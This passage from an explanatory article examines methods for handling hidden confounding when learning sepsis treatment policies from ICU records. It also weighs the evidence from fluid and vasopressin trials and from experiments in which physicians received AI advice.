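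The algorithm carries this pessimistic value back one step and repeats the calculation, so it never multiplies weights over the whole stay. In a simplified mathematical model, Bruns-Smith and Zhou showed that the penalty for this caution grows only with the logarithm of Γ. The penalty grows in proportion to the number of decisions if disturbances to the patient's condition fade, but it can grow exponentially if they build on themselves. Disturbances in septic shock can either fade or build, so the slower growth isn't guaranteed.

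A simulation tested the method with a hidden factor that made an aggressive treatment either helpful or harmful. The simulated doctors could see the factor and chose accordingly, which made the treatment look good on average. Over five decisions, the policy from ordinary fitted Q-iteration had a true value of −2.34. The robust version did better, reaching −1.86 with Γ at 3, and −1.64 when the state also included the previous measurement. It still did much worse than the simple, safe rule of always giving a moderate treatment, which would have scored 0. The test was demanding because the hidden factor tended to persist from step to step, which violates the method's assumption.

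As Bruns-Smith and Zhou raised Γ on the MIMIC-III sepsis data, the learned policy left fewer patients untreated or on fluids alone and gave vasopressors to more. They note that this agrees with studies warning against too much fluid. But the method ranks treatments by their worst cases, so the shift towards vasopressors is not an estimate of their effect on survival.

### Comparing models that fit equally well

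Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, don't set a limit on the hidden cause. They train several models, each of which contains its own version of a hidden cause and has to reproduce the recorded treatments and outcomes. Where the models disagree about the value of a treatment, the data can't settle the question. The researchers call this disagreement *delphic uncertainty* and subtract it from the estimated value:

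$$Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_w\big(Q_w(s,a)\big)$$

$Q_w$ is the value according to model $w$, and λ sets how cautious to be. Unlike the penalties in ordinary pessimistic learning, this penalty doesn't shrink as patients are added. For example, models of the two hospitals with identical records would give different values no matter how many patients the records covered.

In a sepsis simulator where only the doctors knew whether a patient had diabetes, delphic uncertainty was highest for vasopressors, the only treatment whose effect depended on diabetes. Pace and colleagues then used records of over 33,000 real intensive-care stays and hid recorded variables, which they could still use to score the finished policies by doubly robust evaluation. The table gives some of the scores, where higher is better. Γ is the largest ratio between the probabilities of a treatment at two values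 of the hidden variable.

| Hidden variable | Γ | Conservative Q-learning | With delphic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Sepsis diagnosis | 2.8 | 65.4 | 66.2 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 29.1 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| Age | 48.2 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| All 14 variables | about 200 | 59.3 | 62.2 |

The penalty helped most when hiding variables reduced performance most, though it recovered only part of the loss. A higher Γ did not always mean a larger loss. Hiding age lowered the performance of ordinary learning by 3.8 points, while hiding the neurological diagnosis lowered it by 8.6 despite a lower Γ. This makes sense because Γ measures only how much a variable influences treatment, and the bias also depends on how much the variable influences the outcome.

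The scores correct only for the variables that Pace and colleagues deliberately hid, so anything missing from the original records could still bias the scores. Hess and colleagues describe the approach as a heuristic without theoretical guarantees. The trained models are a small sample of the models that would fit, and they could all give the same answer and still be wrong.

### Choosing a credible Γ

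The data don't determine Γ, so an analyst who wants to defend a policy could choose a small value. A safer practice is to report the value at which the conclusion fails and then ask whether confounding that strong is plausible. Namkoong and colleagues suggest consulting the doctors who make the decisions.

Researchers can also compare the unrecorded cause with recorded ones. They predict the doctors' treatment from the full record, then predict the treatment again without one variable, such as lactate, and see how much the predicted odds change. In the sepsis data, Bruns-Smith and Zhou found that leaving out a variable changed the odds by a factor of up to 1.42 in 90% of cases and up to 2.48 in 99%. An analyst might then argue that no unrecorded cause is likely to matter more than the strongest recorded one.

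That argument has weaknesses. Leaving out one variable may change little because others carry similar information, as blood pressure and urine output do when a model lacks lactate. There might be no similar information for a bedside impression, and several hidden causes could act together. In the data of Pace and colleagues, the strongest single variable had a Γ of 48, but all 14 variables together had a Γ of about 200. Even a Γ of 1.42 can have a large effect if the hidden cause persists over many steps. With even odds of treatment at each step, 18 steps would give a ratio of about 550 between the largest and smallest weights.

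Readers also need to know which definition of Γ a paper uses. The doctors in the 1,000-patient example have a Γ of 4 in Tan's model and 16 in Namkoong and colleagues'. If doctors instead treated 90% of severe patients and 60% of mild ones, with equal numbers of each, Γ would be 3 in Tan's model, 6 in Namkoong and colleagues' and 4 in Pace and colleagues'. The worked bounds above use Tan's definition.

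*Negative controls* give more direct evidence. A negative control outcome is something the treatment can't affect but a hidden cause might. For example, today's vasopressor dose can't change how many times a patient was admitted to hospital last year. If patients with the same recorded state but different doses had different numbers of earlier admissions, doctors were probably responding to something missing from the state, such as frailty. The analyst can then find the smallest Γ that would explain this false effect and use it as the minimum Γ in the main analysis. But a negative control can only detect hidden causes that affect it. Earlier admissions might reflect frailty, but they would reveal little about whether a patient looked grey that morning. A Γ found for one outcome also may not apply to another.

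*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses a similar comparison in a study of job training. Officials chose at random who was eligible, which gave separate bounds on the programme's effect. The paper takes the smallest Γ whose lower bound is no higher than the lower bound from the random assignment. Hospital records seldom contain random assignment, but a partial substitute would help.

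### Instruments

An *instrument* is a variable that changes treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. In intensive care, a candidate is the prescribing habit of whichever doctor happens to be on duty. Suppose the rota sends similar groups of 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill, to two doctors. One treats 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones, as before, and 25.8% of this doctor's patients die. The other treats 90% and 30%, and 25.2% die. The second doctor treats ten more patients in every hundred and has 0.6 fewer deaths, so the estimated effect of the drug is

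$$\frac{25.2\%-25.8\%}{60\%-50\%}=-6\text{ percentage points}$$

This is correct, since treating everybody instead of nobody would lower mortality from 30% to 24%. The analyst did not need to know who was severely ill. But in general, the method estimates the effect only for patients whose treatment depends on which doctor they get. If the second doctor's additional patients had all been severely ill, the estimate would have been −10 points.

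The main objection is that doctors who give more vasopressors may differ in other ways, such as starting antibiotics sooner or calling a surgeon earlier. If such habits prevented another 0.6 deaths per hundred patients, the estimated effect of the drug would double to −12 points, because the calculation divides the error by a difference in treatment of only 10%. The weaker the doctors' influence on treatment, the larger this bias. In the Utah study, the choice of doctor had little effect on when patients received antibiotics. Hospitals may also send the sickest patients to particular doctors.

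A policy for a whole stay needs more than one such comparison. Shift changes could provide a new instrument about every 12 hours, but separating the effects of 25 dose combinations would require doctors to differ in many distinct ways. Bruns-Smith and Zhou see sensitivity analysis as the alternative when an instrument's assumptions don't hold.

A related approach, front-door adjustment, uses a recorded variable that carries the whole effect of the treatment. Blood pressure may not meet this condition for vasopressors, because the drugs can also harm patients by narrowing blood vessels in the gut or fingers, and that effect doesn't have to pass through average blood pressure.

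### Proxy variables

A *proxy* is a recorded variable that imperfectly reflects the hidden cause. Adjusting for a proxy in the ordinary way removes only part of the bias. *Proximal* methods try to remove all of it by using two proxies. One may affect treatment but must not directly affect the outcome. The other may be related to the outcome but must not affect treatment or be affected by it.

Suppose nurses check severe patients more often, so that frequent checks appear in the records of 70% of severe patients and 30% of mild ones. A blood test drawn before the treatment decision, with a result that arrives afterwards, is abnormal in the same proportions. Given severity, the two are unrelated. The 500 untreated patients would then look like this:

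| Nurse checks | Patients | Abnormal test | Died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 190 | 85 (44.7%) | 47 (24.7%) |
| Infrequent | 310 | 105 (33.9%) | 43 (13.9%) |

In both rows, mortality is 20 percentage points below the share of abnormal tests. Among all 1,000 patients, treated and untreated, 50% have an abnormal test. The same rule therefore gives a mortality of 30% if nobody is treated, which is exactly right, even though the calculation doesn't use severity. Specialists call such a rule a *bridge function*.

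The result depends on the proxies being informative enough. If the blood test were abnormal in 55% of severe patients and 45% of mild ones, an error of one percentage point in the overall share of abnormal tests would change the estimated mortality by four points. Bruns-Smith and Zhou criticize these methods more generally for relying on an unverifiable *completeness* condition, roughly that the proxies vary with every relevant aspect of the hidden cause. Even when the condition holds, estimation is unstable. The proxies' assumed roles are also debatable, since frequent checks may save lives by catching problems early.

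For sequences of decisions, *proximal reinforcement learning* treats the patient's true condition as a hidden state that the measurements only partly reveal, a setup called a confounded partially observed Markov decision process. Measurements from the previous and current steps can serve as the two proxies. The standard version assumes that doctors respond to the true condition and not to errors in the current reading. In intensive care, doctors may give a vasopressor because a faulty sensor shows low blood pressure, which would break this assumption.

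*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* describes a simulated dosing task in which the best dose depended on a patient's hidden sensitivity. It reports that, under strong confounding, a policy using proxies for that sensitivity kept its high reward while an ordinary policy got worse. The task's designers supplied proxies they knew were related to the hidden variable, whereas a hospital analyst has to argue that the relationship exists.

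### Latent-variable models

*Latent-variable models* try to reconstruct the hidden cause. The analyst assumes, for example, that each patient belongs to one of a few unrecorded groups and specifies how membership influences the measurements, the treatment and survival. An algorithm then estimates each patient's probability of belonging to each group and adjusts for it. In sepsis, the groups might differ in frailty, with age, earlier illnesses, muscle loss and slow recovery from past operations as visible signs.

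If the assumed structure is right, the model may recover the policy's true value. But the estimate depends heavily on that structure, and a good fit doesn't confirm it, because different structures can fit the same record. More measurements per patient can rule out some structures, but only if the analyst is willing to assume how those measurements relate to the hidden groups. If the algorithm infers the groups from the whole stay, it could also classify a patient who deteriorated because of a bad treatment decision as frail from the start, and the model would then attribute the harm to frailty.

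## Randomised trials and experiments with doctors

Randomly assigning patients to get more or less fluid makes anything a doctor might notice, such as grey skin or a family's wishes, about equally common in both groups, even if nobody recorded it. No analysis of old records can do this. As of December 2026, there was no known randomised trial of a learned sepsis policy in real patients. The closest substitutes are trials that compared two general strategies for fluids and vasopressors, and experiments in which doctors saw a policy's advice on written or simulated cases.

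### Trials of less fluid and earlier vasopressors

On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. The CLOVERS trial, reported in *Early Restrictive or Liberal Fluid Management for Sepsis-Induced Hypotension* (Shapiro, Douglas and colleagues, 2023), tested a change in the same direction. It randomly assigned 1,563 patients at 60 American centres to restrictive or liberal use of fluid. All had a suspected infection and a systolic pressure (the peak pressure of each heartbeat) below 100 mmHg after at least a litre of fluid. For the next 24 hours, doctors treated the restrictive group mainly with vasopressors and added fluid only for signs of severe depletion. They started the liberal group on two more litres of fluid and kept vasopressors in reserve.

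ARISE FLUIDS made a similar comparison in 2026. The table sets its results, from Peake and colleagues, beside those of CLOVERS.

| | CLOVERS, less fluid | CLOVERS, more fluid | ARISE FLUIDS, less fluid | ARISE FLUIDS, more fluid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median fluid in 24 hours after randomisation | 1.3 litres | 3.4 litres | 1.1 litres | 2.2 litres |
| Received a vasopressor in that time | 59.0% | 37.2% | 86.5% | 67.6% |
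| Died before discharge home, by day 90 | 14.0% | 14.9% | – | – |
| Died anywhere by day 90 | 22.4% | 21.9% | 16.4% | 14.4% |

The main outcome in CLOVERS was death before discharge home. The difference was 0.9 percentage points in favour of less fluid, with a 95% interval from 4.4 points in favour to 2.6 against. The safety board stopped the trial early because outcomes in the two groups were so similar. In ARISE FLUIDS, slightly more patients died with early vasopressors, but the interval for the relative risk was 0.85 to 1.54. Both trials took place mostly or entirely in emergency departments, whereas the AI Clinician learned from intensive care records. Shapiro and colleagues cite an earlier trial, CLASSIC, which compared restricted with standard fluid in patients already in intensive care and also found no difference in deaths at 90 days.

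These results don't show that the AI Clinician's average advice is wrong, but they provide no evidence that it saves lives. The policy's estimated value implied almost no deaths in a group of patients of whom 16.4% had died. Even the most favourable end of the CLOVERS interval is only about a quarter of that reduction. If the policy could save that many patients, nearly all of the benefit would have to come from matching doses to individuals.

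Before the CLOVERS trial began, observational data had helped make the case for restricting fluid. Shapiro and colleagues warn that studies linking fluid volume to outcomes are confounded by indication.

### Why an average result does not settle individual doses

Suppose half of all patients have a mortality of 12% with less fluid and 18% with more, and the other half have the reverse. A trial comparing the two treatments would find 15% mortality in both arms. A policy that gave every patient the better treatment for them would lower mortality to 12%, and one that gave every patient the worse treatment would raise it to 18%. The trial's average result would be the same in either case.

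Whether such groups exist in sepsis is uncertain. *Fluids in sepsis*, a 2026 review, says that some patients probably do better with less fluid and others with more, but that researchers have yet to characterise them. CLOVERS found no clear difference in any subgroup chosen in advance, including patients with heart failure or pneumonia. The largest gap was among the 73 patients on dialysis, whose mortality was 20 percentage points lower with less fluid, though the confidence interval ran from 42 points lower to 1.5 higher.

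*Advances in resuscitation and deresuscitation* reports that a later analysis of 196 CLOVERS patients with advanced kidney disease found lower mortality with less fluid. This is only weak confirmation, because some of the same deaths count in both results. *Fluid management for sepsis-induced hypotension in patients with advanced chronic kidney disease*, the report of that analysis, indicates that its patients included people already on dialysis.

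Trial data could still test a simplified learned policy that recommends either the restrictive or the liberal strategy for each patient, using only measurements from before randomisation. An analyst would compare patients assigned to the recommended strategy with patients assigned to the other one. With a correct policy in the example above, mortality would be 12% in the first group and 18% in the second. Since every patient had an even chance of either strategy, the analyst wouldn't need to estimate the doctors' treatment probabilities. But this wouldn't test a policy that resets the dose every four hours, because doctors still chose the later doses under both strategies.

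The trials also left out some of the patients for whom unrecorded information matters most. In CLOVERS, the treating doctor had to agree that either strategy would be suitable. ARISE FLUIDS excluded patients with limits on their care and those whom doctors judged unsuitable. It randomised 1,000 of the 2,080 eligible patients. A doctor who is sure from the bedside that a patient needs fluid won't enrol that patient, so the results apply mainly to patients whose doctors were undecided.

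### A learned rule for starting vasopressin

Doctors may add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, when norepinephrine doesn't raise blood pressure enough. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to find out when to start it in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*. The OVISS study is one of the most careful attempts to learn a sepsis policy from records, and it openly addresses hidden confounding.

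The reinforcement learning rule decided each hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to start vasopressin in patients with septic shock who were already on norepinephrine. It was trained on 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals and tested mainly on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. Its reward combined survival to discharge with changes in lactate, blood pressure, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose.

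The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of the external test patients, whereas their doctors started it in 31%. It would also have started the drug when patients were less ill, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. Weighted importance sampling favoured the rule. In a separate analysis that adjusted for patients' changing condition, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when care matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

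To judge whether an unrecorded cause could explain this, Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an *E-value*. It rests on a formula for the largest bias, as a ratio of risks, that a hidden cause can produce:

$$\frac{R_T\,R_D}{R_T+R_D-1}$$

Here $R_T$ is the strength of the cause's link with treatment and $R_D$ the strength of its link with death, both as risk ratios. The E-value is the strength at which two equal links would just explain the result. In OVISS it was 1.46. Setting both $R_T$ and $R_D$ to 1.46 in the formula gives 1.11, which cancels the observed effect, because an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of roughly 0.90 when deaths are this common.

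An E-value of 1.46 is not very reassuring. The two links needn't be equally strong. In the example of 1,000 patients who look identical in the record, severely ill patients are five times as likely to die as mildly ill ones, so $R_D$ is 5 and an $R_T$ of about 1.14 could be enough. The E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect is only about 1.27. The formula also treats the comparison as a single choice, while the rule makes a choice every hour, and the effect of a lasting cause can compound over many decisions.

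Kalimouttou and colleagues added two tests with negative controls. First, they found no association between following the rule and dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour (odds ratio 1.17, 0.94 to 1.44). But hidden severity affects whether patients die, not whether the hour is odd or even, so this test could hardly have detected it. Second, they replaced the learned rule with one that always started vasopressin two hours after shock began, and found no clear association with death (1.10, 0.94 to 1.30). That test is more relevant, but starting vasopressin at two hours might itself help or harm patients, which would make a null result hard to interpret.

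The estimated benefit also depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. It was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour steps, weighted the parts of the reward equally, or lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95. Adding characteristics of the hospital and intensive care unit in the Pittsburgh data gave an odds ratio of 0.87, with an interval that just included 1.

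Other evidence favours the rule. Among the external hospitals, doctors in Boston gave vasopressin to nearly half of their patients and those in the Pittsburgh hospitals to about a quarter, yet the association was in the same direction. Doctors reserve vasopressin for the sickest patients, so ordinary confounding by indication would also tend to make a rule that treats so many patients look worse.

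Limits on care could have the opposite effect, because the analysis would count dying patients whose families had declined a second vasopressor as patients whose care departed from the rule. Kalimouttou and colleagues don't mention such limits among the variables they describe. They acknowledge that the models lacked data on the source of infection and when doctors brought it under control.

Trials of vasopressin only partly support the rule. *OVISS*, The Bottom Line's appraisal of the study, points out that the two main trials, VASST and VANISH, did not show a significant reduction in deaths. Kalimouttou and colleagues note that VASST suggested a benefit in less severe shock, which would fit with starting earlier, but the evidence that the effect differed by severity was weak (p = 0.10). Neither trial tested when to add vasopressin to norepinephrine, so they don't refute the rule either.

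The kidney results give more reason for caution. In OVISS, following the rule was associated with less than half the odds of needing kidney replacement therapy (odds ratio 0.47, 0.46 to 0.49). According to The Bottom Line, the earlier trials didn't show much improvement in kidney dysfunction. The treatments and outcomes in OVISS and the trials are not identical, but such a large association would be surprising if the drug does little for the kidneys.

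Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside. The critical care specialist Natalie Achamallah said in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

### Advice that scored well overall and poorly in complex cases

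Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested a sepsis system both on old records and with doctors in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. The system is simpler than the AI Clinician. It uses a neural network trained on MIMIC-IV to find the 100 cases most similar to the current patient's. It then groups those cases by the treatment given over the next four hours and recommends the treatment with the lowest share of deaths.

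There are 12 possible treatments, so each would have about eight cases if doctors used them equally. The system makes no further adjustment for why similar patients got different treatments, which leaves it exposed to confounding by indication. The paper's sample screen recommends stopping fluids and weaning the patient off all vasopressors. That may be right for this patient, but a confounded system would also tend to recommend it, because doctors wean patients who are recovering.

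Sivaraman and colleagues first used weighted importance sampling to evaluate the advice on 6,928 patients held out from training. They then looked at four overlapping kinds of complex case.

| Patients | Number | System's value minus doctors' value (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6,928 | 2.97 (1.22 to 4.61) |
| SOFA score of 10 or more | 1,819 | 2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) |
| Abnormal results in at least five body systems or test groups | 1,465 | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) |
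| Many plausible treatments | 1,104 | −1.70 (−4.97 to 3.72) |
| Widely differing plausible treatments | 2,767 | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) |

The system did better than the doctors overall, but its estimated value was lower than theirs in three of the four complex groups. None of those three differences was statistically significant on its own. The system's performance dropped compared with simpler cases, and this drop was statistically significant for patients with many abnormal results and for those with widely differing options. High SOFA scores made little difference, so Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that complexity rather than severity was the problem.

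The overall gain looks too large to take literally. The reward was +15 for survival and −15 for death, with small adjustments for changes in SOFA score, so a difference of 2.97 points corresponds to roughly 10 percentage points of mortality. That is more than twice the largest benefit within the CLOVERS confidence interval for its change of strategy. The system's recommendations also matched the doctors' vasopressor decisions 90.5% of the time and their fluid decisions 67.6% of the time, which limited its opportunity to save that many more patients. As with other importance-sampling estimates, an unrecorded cause could have distorted the figures for any of the groups.

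### The experiment with 228 physicians

For the second part of the study, Sivaraman and colleagues wrote descriptions of six complex MIMIC-IV cases. A panel of five sepsis experts, who didn't see the system's advice, rated 14 to 16 possible treatments for each case from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help). The researchers counted the top-rated treatments as optimal.

They then randomly assigned 228 American critical care physicians to one of three kinds of advice. Each physician made decisions on four to six cases and got no advice on one of them, chosen at random. The last column of the table gives estimates of how physicians would have done if they had always followed the advice.

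| Advice shown | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than the recommendation itself. They also did better than physicians who saw options to avoid (odds ratio 2.08, 1.39 to 3.12). Their advantage over unaided physicians was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.077). The preregistered analysis, which used the full seven-point ratings, gave an even smaller advantage (odds ratio 1.22, 0.89 to 1.67). The experiment therefore doesn't show that the advice improved decisions.

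Poor advice left decisions no worse, and possibly better, because physicians often moved towards the recommendation without accepting it. When the recommendation was poor, they chose a neighbouring treatment, such as the same fluid with a different vasopressor plan, in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% for unaided physicians. These neighbouring treatments were far more likely to be optimal than treatments further away. A few physicians wrote that the advice had made them think again about the patient.

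Physicians chose the exact treatment recommended in 26.8% of decisions when they received advice, up from 8.0% without it. The increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones.

The physicians also had more information than the system, because the case descriptions added examination findings, scans and other details from discharge notes to the numerical data that the system used. In one case, a man with advanced pancreatic cancer had declined resuscitation but wanted aggressive treatment to get home to his family. A policy learned from coded data doesn't account for such details. The gap between 31.8% and 47.1% may partly reflect this missing information, though the experiment didn't separate it from other weaknesses of the system. Many physicians said they relied on context, such as a bedside assessment, or wanted the system to use more of it.

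The panel's ratings reflect clinical judgement rather than patient outcomes. If the system had discovered a treatment that works better than specialists believe, the panel would have marked it as a mistake. The ratings do avoid one weakness of the records, because the experts weren't inferring a drug's effect from which past patients happened to receive it. But their judgement could be wrong for other reasons, and they disagreed enough to need a discussion on 28 of the 88 treatment options.

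### What doctors do with the AI Clinician's advice

Earlier experiments tested whether doctors change their doses when they see a recommendation. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, showed 86 intensive care doctors 16 patient cases each. For each case, a doctor saw either no advice, what other doctors had prescribed, the AI Clinician's dose, or that dose with an explanation.

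The AI Clinician's recommended dose shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres an hour and vasopressors by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with no advice. Other doctors' prescriptions had a slightly smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. Listing the measurements that most affected the AI's recommendation had no additional influence. Doctors who said they found these explanations useful didn't follow the advice more closely than the others. The study measured only influence, so its results don't show whether the new doses were better.

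In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 24 intensive care clinicians thought aloud while using a version of the AI Clinician on real past cases. Some ignored the advice throughout, some accepted or rejected it whole, and some relied on at least part of it in every decision. Others negotiated, following one part of a recommendation while changing or delaying another. In the 2026 experiment, physicians similarly tended to accept the fluid advice and adjust the vasopressor. Both findings count against the fifth premise of the argument for the AI Clinician, because off-policy evaluation doesn't estimate the value of treatment that combines the system's advice with clinicians' own changes.

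Doctors are fairly good at noticing extreme advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues put 38 physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a nurse played by a researcher and a screen showing AI recommendations. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if requests for a senior opinion are included.

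The researchers had made up the recommendations, and the unsafe ones were severe overdoses or underdoses. Hidden confounding would more often produce advice that is only somewhat wrong and looks reasonable for the recorded measurements. The physicians looked more often at the unsafe recommendations than at the safe ones, but they didn't check the patient's chart or the monitor any more often after seeing them. The study doesn't show how many physicians would catch a moderate error.

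### Learned policies at the bedside

In 2023, Guangyu Wang, Xiaohong Liu and colleagues reported a small trial in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*. A learned policy guided insulin dosing for 16 hospital patients, whose average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre. The trial had no control group, so it can't show that the policy did better than doctors would have. Glucose is also an easier target than survival in sepsis, because it responds within hours and staff can measure it repeatedly, so they can soon spot a bad dose.

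In sepsis, the AI Clinician appears to have come closest to this stage. After the shadow-mode study, the team planned a second study, XP2, in which the system would run in real time on bedside computers in four London intensive care units, according to the registry entry on Veeva. No results from XP2 had been found by December 2026.

Even if XP2 went well, it would not settle whether the policy saves lives. Syfrah, another trial registry, lists it as a prospective observational study with no random assignment. The study excludes patients who are not to receive full active care, such as those who would not be given vasopressors, and patients whom doctors don't expect to survive for 24 hours. The researchers can apply these criteria by asking the doctors on duty, whereas the AI Clinician's developers had to guess from old records what doctors had judged.

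## What proof should be required before a learned policy guides care

Without a randomised trial of a learned sepsis policy, hospitals would have to decide what other evidence, if any, could justify using the policy. Some researchers want a randomised trial first. Others would accept a careful study of existing records when the change to practice is small, or would build up evidence in stages. A more permissive view is that having a doctor make the final decision is a sufficient safeguard.

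### Questions for a study of past records

In their 2019 guidelines, Gottesman and colleagues gave readers three questions to ask about any such study. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal of the AI Clinician team were co-authors.

1. **Did the algorithm have every variable that influenced the decisions?** A doctor can't dose a vasopressor well without knowing about the patient's heart disease and the past 24 hours, and neither can an algorithm.
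2. **How big was the "big data" really?** The number that matters is the effective sample size, not the number of patients in the database.
3. **Will the system behave as intended on future patients?** A policy rewarded only for reaching a blood pressure target could learn to overdose vasopressors. A sound policy could also fail at another hospital, or at the same one a year later if standards of treatment have changed.

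Gottesman and colleagues wrote that the effective sample size is larger when a policy stays close to what doctors already do. They concluded that learning from records will be more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments.

In the 2024 position paper that found unstable rankings of sepsis algorithms, Luo, Pan and colleagues also called for a re-examination of reinforcement learning for treatment sequences. They objected that studies often leave out simple comparisons, such as a naive rule or a model that just imitates doctors. Without these comparisons, a reader can't tell whether reinforcement learning added anything.

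These questions can expose a weak study, but the records alone can't settle the first one.

### A randomised trial first

The AI Clinician and vasopressin rule papers both call for prospective trials before clinical use. Random assignment removes the need to assume that the record includes every confounder. A trial that shows doctors the advice and lets them decide whether to follow it also measures the system's effect in practice, where doctors may reject some of the advice.

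The main objection to requiring a trial is the number of patients it would need. A trial needs about 13,000 patients, more than eight times as many as CLOVERS enrolled, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 22% to 20%. If the advice changed the care of only a third of the patients, a two-point fall in their mortality would lower overall mortality by 0.67 points, and the trial would need about 120,000 patients.

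Whole-unit assignment can make large trials affordable. Semler, Self and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Crystalloids versus Saline in Critically Ill Adults*, compared two kinds of intravenous fluid in 15,802 patients by having five intensive care units switch between them every month. Advice is harder to switch off than a bag of fluid, because doctors remember what they have learned from it. A trial of a learned policy might therefore have to assign each unit permanently to one arm, in what statisticians call a parallel *cluster trial*. Patients in the same unit tend to have similar outcomes, so this increases the required number of patients by a factor of

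$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of patients per unit and $\rho$ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 200 patients per unit and a correlation of 0.01, the trial would need about three times as many.

A second objection is that models change faster than trials can test them. An *adaptive* trial can drop arms that do badly and add new ones under a standing protocol. REMAP-CAP, an international trial in severe pneumonia, added treatments for Covid-19 this way in 2020. New versions of a policy could enter such a trial too, though researchers would have to compare patients treated under each version with other patients from the same period. A hospital could also leave some policies unchanged for the length of a trial, such as the AI Clinician, which is a table with one treatment for each of 750 patient states.

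Sequential multiple-assignment randomised trials assign treatment at random more than once. In sepsis, investigators might first randomly assign patients to more or less fluid. Six hours later, they could randomly assign those still in shock to vasopressin or a higher dose of norepinephrine. Sequential ignorability would then hold by design for both decisions, so researchers could use the trial data to learn a policy as well as test one. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) describes work by Kosorok and Moodie in which such trials supply the data for reinforcement learning. The design suits two or three decisions with a few options each, but it could not cover 25 dose combinations every four hours.

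Patients might also go without a better treatment while the trial runs. This objection holds only if the policy is probably better than current care, and the evidence for the AI Clinician is too weak to establish that. The cost of a trial is a more serious objection, but if a policy changes care so little that no feasible trial could detect the benefit, the benefit per patient is small and a hospital has limited gains to expect from using it.

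### Target trial emulation for small changes

Some questions will never get a trial, and doctors have to treat patients anyway. For these, Hernán and Robins (2016) proposed a discipline for observational research in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial When a Randomized Trial Is Not Available*. The analyst first writes the protocol of the trial they would like to run, then copies each part as closely as the data allow. For the question of whether to start vasopressin early in septic shock, the steps could look like this:

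1. **Eligibility.** Include adults in shock who are on norepinephrine and have not had vasopressin, judged only by what was known at that moment.
2. **Strategies.** Compare starting vasopressin within six hours with not starting it in that time.
3. **Assignment.** A trial would randomise. The emulation adjusts for the recorded reasons why doctors chose one strategy or the other.
4. **Follow-up.** Start the clock for everyone when they become eligible, and stop it at 90 days.
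5. **Outcome.** Count deaths by day 90.
6. **Contrast.** Decide whether to estimate the effect of being assigned to a strategy or of actually following it.
7. **Analysis.** Fix the statistical method that estimates this effect.

The fourth step prevents what epidemiologists call *immortal time bias*, an error that can occur even without hidden causes. Suppose vasopressin has no effect, and 100 of 1,000 patients die in the first six hours, before anyone gives it. At hour six, doctors give the drug to a random half of the 900 survivors, and 20% of each half later die. An analyst who compares all treated patients with all untreated patients finds 90 deaths among 450 (20%) and 190 among 550 (34.5%). The drug seems to save many lives because everyone who died before hour six counts as untreated.

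In the emulation, the 100 patients who died early had followed both strategies up to their deaths, so the analyst counts them under both. Each strategy then starts with 1,000 patients. After hour six, the 450 patients who followed a given strategy also stand in for the 450 who did not. Mortality is 28% under both strategies, which correctly shows no effect.

Emulation has corrected some notorious errors. For example, observational studies had suggested that hormone therapy protects against heart disease, but a trial later contradicted them. *Observational Studies Analyzed Like Randomized Experiments* (Hernán, Alonso and colleagues, 2008) reanalysed one of those studies and found that women who started hormones had a 42% higher risk of heart disease in the first two years. This was broadly in line with the trial, although the confidence interval included no effect.

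Hoffman, Schenck and colleagues (2022) emulated a trial of corticosteroids using data from 3,298 hospital patients with Covid-19. They estimated that the drugs would lower 28-day mortality from 32.2% to 25.7%, an odds ratio of about 0.73. The pooled odds ratio from actual trials was 0.66. Ordinary regression models on the same patients gave hazard ratios from 0.50 to 1.08, depending on how the analysts defined treatment and follow-up. The trial results were already known, so this was an easier test than predicting them.

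In the largest comparison, *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (2023), Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues emulated 32 drug trials using insurance claims. The correlation between the trial results and the emulated results was 0.82 overall, 0.93 in the 16 trials they could copy closely, and 0.53 in the other 16. The researchers divided the trials this way after seeing the results, so the contrast may be somewhat exaggerated. Many of the trials also compared one drug with another for similar patients, which limits confounding by indication. An analyst comparing higher and lower vasopressor doses in septic shock rarely has that advantage.

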